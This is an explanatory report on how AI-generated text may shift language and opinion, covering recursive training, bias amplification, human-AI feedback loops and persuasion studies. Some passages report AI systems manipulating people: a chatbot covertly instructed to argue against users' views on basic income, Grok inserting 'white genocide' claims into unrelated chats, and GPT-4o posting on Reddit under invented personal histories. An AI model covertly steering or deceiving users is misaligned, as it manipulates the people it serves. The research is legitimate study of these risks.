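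AI-influenced text is common on the web. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, cite a crawl of 900,000 English web pages first found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI-generated text. That figure includes pages that AI wrote only in part, so the share of AI-written words is presumably lower.

### How rare content disappears

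In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on existing text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that output, and so on. Each generation lost some information about the original text, which they called model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three sources of error: each model learns from a limited sample, can't represent every pattern in it, and learns imperfectly even the patterns it can represent.

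Rare content disappears first. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the probability that a word with frequency *p* is missing from a generated batch of *M* words as (1 − *p*)^*M*. A word that normally appears once in 10,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000 words and a 5% chance with 30,000. If the next model learns only from a batch that lacks the word, the word is permanently lost.

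This process reduces variety without favouring a side. Suppose 10% of posts express a minority view, and each model learns from 1,000 posts that the previous one generated. The minority's share typically moves by about one percentage point per generation, and it is as likely to rise as to fall. Eventually only one view remains. This is the minority view 10% of the time, so its average share across many repetitions is still 10%. With a million posts per generation, the share would typically move by only 0.03 percentage points.

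Riis distinguishes this random loss from selection, in which publishing, ranking or checking favours some texts over others. A tool's directional bias is more like selection, because adding more text doesn't average it out. Losing variety can also shift an average if the rare views are all on one side. If 90 posts score 50 and ten score 90, the average is 54, and it falls to 50 when the rare view disappears.

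### Keeping the old data and adding new human text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that most earlier studies had replaced the old training data in every round, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained small models from scratch on simple children's stories. When each model learned only from its predecessor's stories, errors kept increasing, and by the eighth round one model was producing words like "possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell.

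They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the error has an upper limit if new data is added to the old. Round *n* then adds an error proportional to 1/*n*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. If new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount and the error grows without limit.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even with accumulation, the final model can perform worse than one trained only on real data. But in *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and concluded that several of the best-known scenarios are easy to avoid.

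The proof covers random errors, which partly cancel, whereas a bias that always points the same way adds up differently. Suppose each model's text is one point more favourable to AI in schools than the text it learned from. If developers keep all the old data and add an equal batch of AI text each time, generation *n* adds 1/*n* points instead of 1/*n*². The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but slowly, reaching only 5.2 points after 100 generations.

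New human text limits how far the bias can build up. If a share *h* of each model's training text is new human writing and the rest comes from the previous model, the bias follows the push-and-return recursion, with *h* as the fading rate. If each generation adds a bias of *b*, the total levels off at *b*/*h*. The table gives the distance in points between the model's text and the human average when *b* is 1.

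| Generation | Previous model's text only | Old data kept, no new human text | 10% new human text | 50% new human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 2.71 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 4.10 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 6.51 | 2.00 |
| Limit | none | none | 10 | 2 |

Keeping the old data as well as adding human text would slow the growth but leave the limit unchanged.

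For text that AI only edits, the limit should be much lower, because every draft brings in a person's opinion. If polishing moves a post a fifth of the way towards the model's leaning, only a fifth of the model's bias passes to the next generation. Even if AI had edited every text in the training data, the bias would level off at 1.25 points.

However, new human text may also carry the bias. If people's own views had absorbed a fifth of the model's shift, the limit with 50% human text would rise from 2 points to 2.5. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best movies of all time and then writes an article about them without its help. The article's content comes from the model, but AI-text detectors wouldn't flag it.

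### Political leaning across generations

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured political bias directly. They trained GPT-2, a small and now very old model, on 1,518 American news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model wrote its own version of each article, and the researchers used these versions to train the next generation. After training on real news, a classifier labelled 53.7% of the model's articles as right-leaning. This share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round of training on synthetic articles and then levelled off.

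Including 10% of the real, human-written articles in every round was enough to prevent this. After ten rounds, the right-leaning share was 41.9%, lower than at the start. Keeping all the earlier data resulted in a right-leaning share of 42.7%.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that bias can grow even when real data prevents model collapse. They base this on another experiment, which started with only centrist articles. The share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though they kept some real articles in the training data. But those articles were all centrist, so the model's output was becoming more like its human data, not more biased than it. The researchers also had GPT-2 always pick the most probable next word, which can exaggerate a slight preference, just as Bayesian learners exaggerate one when they always choose the most likely grammar.

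In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with tweets by US senators, varying the proportion of left-wing tweets from 0% to 100%. They used several small models over 20 generations, each time starting again from a version that hadn't been trained on tweets, and kept adding human tweets to the training pool. The output generally became more neutral, as neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. Strong biases in either direction shrank, but a moderate left-wing bias grew and a moderate right-wing bias reversed.

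All of these results could occur if the text drifts toward a single point somewhat left of centre. If so, whether a bias "grows" depends on which side of that point the human text starts. The point's exact position is uncertain because another language model judged the tweets, and its ratings may be skewed to the left or right.

Other traits have mostly failed to grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models to show traits such as superstitious optimism, cynicism about people, or pessimism about Nvidia's shares, then trained successive models on their predecessors' output. When the training text consisted of documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs and faded or stayed about the same in the rest. In similar experiments with chat responses, growth usually disappeared when the researchers repeated a run with different random choices.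 Some models became incoherent as a trait grew, including one whose output expressed belief in luck mainly through emojis.

However, Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing only if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so a bias that rose from three points to eight would have counted as stable. They also studied traits they had added to the model themselves, and returned to the original model before each round, which would tend to weaken any trait the original model didn't already favour. This may explain why their results seem to conflict with *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, which treats repeated training as iterated learning and, according to Roe and colleagues, proves that biases in a model's prior grow. A political leaning that the original model already has could therefore persist longer than an added trait.

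Some evidence suggests that social biases grow too. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that training on synthetic text amplified them. The study used repeated training on human data alone as a comparison.

The biases of different models don't necessarily cancel out. Liu and Han had eight small models from six organisations learn from a shared pool of one another's text for five generations. All eight changed in nearly the same direction, and common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 per thousand words to 78. The change slowed considerably over the next five generations. When a quarter of the pool was human text, the models changed in much the same way but were about 1.5 generations behind after five. When half was human text, they were about 2.4 generations behind. These were changes in style, and the study didn't measure opinions.

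### What developers do between generations

Companies filter the web text they train a model on. Before releasing the model, they also train it on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. This later training, known as post-training, can reset a bias, preserve it or strengthen it.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that their geopolitical biases came mostly from post-training. The models were often much more neutral beforehand. At six of seven companies, post-training moved the model towards views associated with the company's country or region. A company's post-training choices could therefore outweigh a slight bias inherited from the web, but they could also add a new one.

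Post-training data can be more one-sided than web text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the web-scale datasets, but 6.29 and 4.47 in two post-training datasets. The stances in the data and the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88, although this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

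One model's habits can also pass to another through saved conversations. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, compared with one point when they used a different dataset. They think the model learned this from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

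Bhatia and colleagues report that ordinary preference training did little to change the models' values, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances. But on abortion, immigration and climate change, all three training methods they tested made the model less neutral and more supportive. With one method, support on climate change rose by 27 percentage points, a large shift compared with the biases of a few points under debate.

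In experiments by Roe and colleagues, models' traits grew most clearly under repeated preference training. In each round, the researchers trained a model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, then started the next round from the resulting model. Some traits grew until they reached an extreme, often while the text remained coherent. The growth mostly stopped when the researchers restarted from the original model each round.

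Users' choices could also reinforce bias. The British writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues usually preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. If a company treated each accepted paragraph as a sign of quality, it would reward any bias in it. Automated scoring may not correct this, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the models companies use to score answers have inherited biases of their own.

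A one-point bias inherited from older AI text would be very hard to isolate in released products, because so much else changes between releases. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive generations of four openly available model lines, including Qwen and Gemma, and found larger changes in their scores on trustworthiness tests than chance would explain.

### When people are part of the loop

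People and models can each narrow what the other learns from. Andrew Peterson calls this knowledge collapse, which he defines as a "progressive narrowing over time (or across technological iterations)" (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). He argues that relying on AI narrows public knowledge. If people ask a chatbot because it is easier than going to a library, they repeat its common answers, and less common ideas become harder to find.

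*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related model in which people either make an effort themselves or use an AI that becomes less useful as more people rely on it. They can end up worse off than before AI. The paper's own model adds AI systems that learn from each other's text. These theories mainly predict a loss of variety, so opinions could become more alike without the average changing.

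*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger prediction that people and AI can convince each other of something false. In its mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and learns from the AI, which learns from everyone. Like the jury with the notepad, people count the same evidence twice because they don't realise that the AI's answer already includes their own opinion.

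The outcome depends on two levels of trust. Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. The group settles on a false answer if:

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which a belief's weight grows or shrinks each time it passes from people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so early beliefs gain nearly seven times their weight in ten round trips. New measurements can't outweigh them, and the group becomes ever more confident in its early errors. With both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so early beliefs lose weight with each round trip and the group finds the right answer.

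Qiu and colleagues call this condition fairly weak, but that depends on how trust changes with group size. If the AI simply averages people's beliefs, *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), and the condition becomes *λ*₂ > 1 for a group of any size. To meet it, people would have to give the AI's belief more weight than its stated confidence justified. The false answer in the model comes from random early errors. A shared bias might push those errors in one direction, but the model doesn't include one.

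They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, using four topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised all their opinions. In one run, opinions about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy started in two camps, averaging near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds. The other topics also ended near one extreme. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the expert and never retrained a model. Some of the movement may have come from the instructions or from GPT-4.1 Nano's existing views.

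### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations, in which 167,062 people used ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, grouped similar ones, and measured how varied the concepts were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

If the loop narrows people's ideas, variety should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model, since gradual changes shouldn't cause a sudden turn. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test, but some other measures gave weaker or conflicting results.

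In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The main result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

Even a clear drop after an update wouldn't show that training on people's conversations had caused it, because a new version might be better at certain tasks or attract different requests. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary. People's messages to a chatbot are also mostly requests, which can become less varied without any change in what people believe. The researchers suggest a more direct test, in which a browser extension would alter chatbot answers for randomly chosen users.

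## Evidence from ordinary use

A direct way to test whether everyday AI use changes beliefs is to alter the answers given to randomly chosen users and then survey everyone. Velez and colleagues did this in the summer of 2026 with a chatbot they had built. They were partly responding to an incident in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A more careful company could try to steer its users without their noticing.

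The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option, and participants could import their preferences from whatever AI they already used. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would become familiar with it. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

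On 4 August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Conversation during the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Told to argue against the user's view on universal basic income | Unrelated topic |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated topic |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against the user's view on universal basic income |

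In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income immediately before and after the conversation. To estimate the covert effect, the researchers compared the stealth group's answers from before the conversation with those of the other two groups combined, since both had used the same chatbot until then. To estimate the effect of open persuasion, they compared the single-conversation group's answers from after the conversation with the control group's.

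The covert instruction allowed the chatbot to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, and then only once, in a sentence or two. The researchers chose the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into everyday questions about money. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

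### A small effect from a small dose

After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side, or 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD. The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On the hypothetical ballot proposal, the effect in the stealth group was one percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

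The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share who had seen the chatbot bring up the topic to 60%. Because the chatbot hedged in some conversations, only 44% of the group had one in which it clearly argued its assigned side.

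Rarity explains only part of the gap. People who did receive persuasive conversations had about 2.7 each, and the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in each, or roughly 150 words in total. That is about 70% of the 212 words typical of the open conversation, but Velez and colleagues estimate that these people moved by only 0.068 SD, which is 19% of the open conversation's effect.

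A passing remark may persuade less than a sustained case, but the timing of the measurements also differed. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, whereas the effects of many covert remarks had days or weeks to fade. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. The gap between the two methods' lasting effects could be much smaller than tenfold.

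### Whether repeated exposure added up

Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks included one of the basic income questions. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD and showed no clear growth. This is weak evidence against accumulation, because each estimate has a margin of error of nearly 0.04 SD, larger than the final effect. An effect that climbed steadily to 0.034 SD would have looked much the same. Most of the group also didn't encounter the topic until the last few weeks.

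The researchers also looked at whether people who received more persuasion changed their opinions more. They replayed each person's earlier conversations with the covert instruction added, to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. People in the top third by this measure later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

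The estimate is too imprecise to show whether extra exposure adds to the effect. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, an overall shift of 0.034 SD from an average of 1.2 conversations would mean 0.028 SD each. The top third by predicted exposure should then have moved about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. Those thirds are usually about two standard deviations apart in predicted exposure, so simple addition predicts that the effect would increase by about 0.015 SD for each standard deviation. The estimated increase was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.038, which is compatible with both no accumulation and simple addition.

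A comparison by timing is more suggestive. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had written a message that gave the chatbot an opening during the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had done so during the week before it. The second group includes the first, so the table separates them using a rough calculation from the published averages.

| Most recent opening | People | Effect (SD) |
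|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 |
| One to seven days earlier | 1,211 | about 0.04 |
| None in the past week | 732 | about −0.03 |

The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Rapid fading is one possible explanation for this pattern. Another is that people who had an opening the day before the survey probably talk to the chatbot more, and may have heard the argument more often. People were not randomly assigned to the rows, and Velez and colleagues do not treat the comparison as causal.

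### How quickly a shift faded

A side experiment gives a better measure of fading. In late July, before the main experiment, the researchers randomly gave participants one of two versions of the chatbot. One argued that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up, and the other gave both sides. They then paid everyone to discuss social media, so the subject came up often.

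The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations (SD), and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. The researchers kept asking the same questions until the end of September. The first figure in the table is 0.173 rather than 0.168 because the follow-up analysis used a slightly different baseline. The last column shows how much of the shift would remain if 2.5% of it faded every day.

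| Weeks after first survey | Measured shift (SD) | Shift with steady fading (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.059 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| About 9 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

Fading at a steady rate fits the measurements reasonably well, but each measurement has a margin of error of about 0.08 SD, so other patterns would fit too. If the shift fades by 2.5% a day, half of it disappears in about four weeks. At that rate, the push-and-return recursion gives a long-run shift of about 40 times a single push for someone exposed every day, and about six times for someone exposed once a week. With a daily push of only 0.01 SD, the total shift would level off at 0.4 SD and would reach 90% of that level in three months.

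The effect therefore fades too slowly for fading alone to prevent drift. But the calculation again assumes that later pushes work as well as the first. It also relies on data from a single topic, and the researchers did not register the analysis in advance.

The shift in people's beliefs about whether scientists agree that social media is harmful was still about 0.1 SD after eight weeks, while the shift in their overall opinion of social media was small at first and soon undetectable. People may remember a factual claim for longer than they keep an attitude. If so, a tool that slightly misstates the evidence could have a longer-lasting effect than one that makes a post more enthusiastic.

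### What carries over to editing tools

The chatbot could argue for a position only when the subject came up, and most political subjects rarely did. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. An editing tool does not have this limit, because its user has already chosen the subject. Each edit would presumably persuade less than an argument, but people in the autocomplete experiments moved towards the position the tool's suggestions favoured while writing their own essays.

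The experiment also showed a drawback of covert persuasion that may not apply to editing. Compared with the control group, people in the stealth group were 0.13 SD more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this would discourage companies from trying covert persuasion. Companies that make editing tools can have the opposite incentive, because the British writers in Röttger's study usually preferred the AI's version to their own.

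Another difference is that the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed 903 people away from basic income and 519 towards it. Opponents moved 0.057 SD towards basic income, and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. Unlike the shifts from a directional bias, these nearly cancelled, and the average opinion of the whole group moved by less than 0.01 SD.

The experiment also couldn't measure whether opinions spread from person to person. The participants were scattered across three states, few of them would have known each other, and the researchers didn't track what they said to friends or posted online. In network simulations, the amplification happens as opinions spread between people. To test for this, researchers would have to assign whole communities, such as workplaces or online forums, to different versions of a tool and then survey the members who never used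 it.

### How often people talk to chatbots about politics

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 conversations with Claude during one week in September. In the United States, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

The shares of American conversations about politics and elections rose sharply as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the question was about a judicial race or ballot measure. Voters know little about these contests and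 have few other sources, so a slight slant in an AI tool's answers might matter more there than in a Senate race.

A narrower definition produces a much lower figure. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis published by the newsletter Free Systems, used data from April and May 2026 that sorted each conversation by its main topic. Politics accounted for about half a percent of conversations, ranking 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Eight states in the data held primaries in May, and their share of political conversations rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later.

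How often people discuss politics with a chatbot determines whether small pushes can build up. Suppose someone has ten conversations a week and 2.5% of any shift in their opinion fades each day. If 5.75% of the conversations touch on politics, that is one every 12 days, and repeated pushes would add up to almost four times the effect of a single push. If only 0.5% are political, that is one every 20 weeks, and each push would have almost vanished before the next arrived. Real use is less even. Some people discuss politics with a chatbot every day, but Velez and colleagues point out that the most politically engaged people are also usually the hardest to persuade.

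Judging by the same data, people seldom use Claude to write about politics. Nearly half of political requests ended in an explanation and more than a fifth in an analysis or summary. Only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation, and few produced a document. But the data cover only one company's chatbot, and the AI writing tools most relevant to opinion drift are built into social networks and email programs. Someone who would never open Claude to polish a post about gun control might still press an "Improve" button next to the text.

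### The dispute over persuasion outside the laboratory

AI can almost certainly persuade people who have agreed to listen. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the debaters had researched the issue in advance and could win £1,000. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information more quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length.

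People disagree about how much this matters when nobody is paid to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He describes an experiment with more than 42,000 British participants in which conversations with AI moved opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. The conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages, which implies that the messages moved opinions by about 7 points. A social media post is also a single written message, though an AI tool usually supplies only part of its argument.

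Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. He points out that campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and that Republicans, who spent about 90% of that, lost heavily. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point impact scale, and many replied to their own posts because nobody else did.

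Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, rates today's AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in general. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and notes that the fundraising success Hackenburg and colleagues reported involved donations of fractions of a pound.

But Linch also describes a case where AI text seemed to persuade people in ordinary use. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments written by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Readers thought the comments came from people, as readers of AI-edited posts usually do. However, the forum attracts people who are open to persuasion, and the AI invented personal histories,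 including one as a trauma counsellor, which goes far beyond polishing a person's writing.

The argument about attention is convincing for campaign chatbots and fake accounts, which have to find an audience, but less so for editing tools. An edited post reaches everyone who already follows the writer and benefits from whatever trust they have in that person. Tadepalli's examples all involve someone trying to persuade strangers, so their failure is weak evidence about a bias that arrives in messages from friends. An editing tool's influence would depend on how much it changes a post and whether the change moves readers at all.

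Velez and colleagues accept that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. In a state with seven million voters, if a third of them used a chatbot that shifted votes by one percentage point, about 23,000 people would change their vote. That is close to the 20,000 that Naaman thought could swing Pennsylvania. But the one-point estimate is very uncertain, and the researchers would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election than on basic income. The chatbot would also have to push everyone towards the same candidate.

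A brief shift in opinion could decide an election without becoming opinion drift, because a vote still counts if the voter's mind changes back a week later. People also ask chatbots about elections far more often on election day than in September, and the covert chatbot's effect appeared largest within 24 hours of an opening. In a close vote, the timing of a bias may therefore matter more than whether it builds up over months.

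### Words that spread from AI into writing and speech

Changes in vocabulary are the clearest sign that patterns in AI tools' output can spread through a population. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They used each word's frequency before ChatGPT to project its frequency in 2024, then looked for words that appeared far more often than projected. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often. From the excess use of such words, they estimated that language models had been used on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

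The Covid pandemic also changed scientific vocabulary abruptly, but the words that became more common then were mostly nouns connected to the disease. In 2024 they were mostly stylistic words, such as verbs and adjectives, which a new research topic can't easily explain.

These abstracts show that scientists used the tools, but not that the tools influenced how scientists express themselves, because someone can let a model polish an abstract without noticing the word "delves". Speech is a better test, since software doesn't edit unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. Words that ChatGPT favours, including "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release.

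Some of the speakers may have been reading from scripts that AI had helped write. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore looked at 22.1 million words from unscripted podcasts about science and technology. Words associated with language models had become moderately more common since 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. Comparing the words with their synonyms controls for changes in what people talk about, but the words that became more common may already have been coming into fashion. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the rise.

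The word "delve" isn't associated with either side of any political issue. Adopting it doesn't require people to disagree with friends or admit a mistake, as changing an opinion may. Changes in vocabulary are also much easier to trace to AI. "Delves" was rare in abstracts before ChatGPT and has no obvious connection to events, while a rise in support for nuclear energy could come from electricity prices, a war or a new government.

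Researchers would learn more from tracking words that imply a position than from neutral ones. If a tool consistently replaced "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented immigrants", they could check whether its users began to say "undocumented immigrants" when they weren't using the tool. This would still measure only the opinions people express, which may differ from the ones they hold.

### Looking for drift in opinion data

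Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in election results. He argues that if AI messages had changed many minds late in the midterm campaign, the side that used them most should have done better than its polls predicted. Republicans did most of the spending on AI advertisements, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is reasonable evidence against a large late effect of campaign advertising. It can't rule out a small one, because polls are often wrong by several points for other reasons, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. It is less informative about gradual drift, because if AI text tools had moved opinions slowly over two years, the polls would already have included the change and there would have been no late swing.

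A better method would be to compare populations that gained or lost a tool at different times, as the Free Systems analysis did with states that held early and late primaries. For example, a platform might introduce an editing button in one country a year before another, or remove it, as LinkedIn did. Researchers could then check whether opinions moved toward the tool's measured bias in one place and not the other, especially on issues where the bias is strongest.

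Such a study would need large surveys. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, and researchers survey 1,000 people before a tool's launch and another 1,000 after it. The margin of error on the change would be about 2.6 points. The Friedkin-Johnsen calculation for a platform where AI edits 38% of posts gave a long-run shift of 2.4 points, so even that could go undetected. With 10,000 people in each survey, the margin would fall to 0.8 points. Reducing it to 0.2 points, the calculated shift for a platform like Reddit, would take more than 170,000 people in each survey, and adding a comparison country would double the total.
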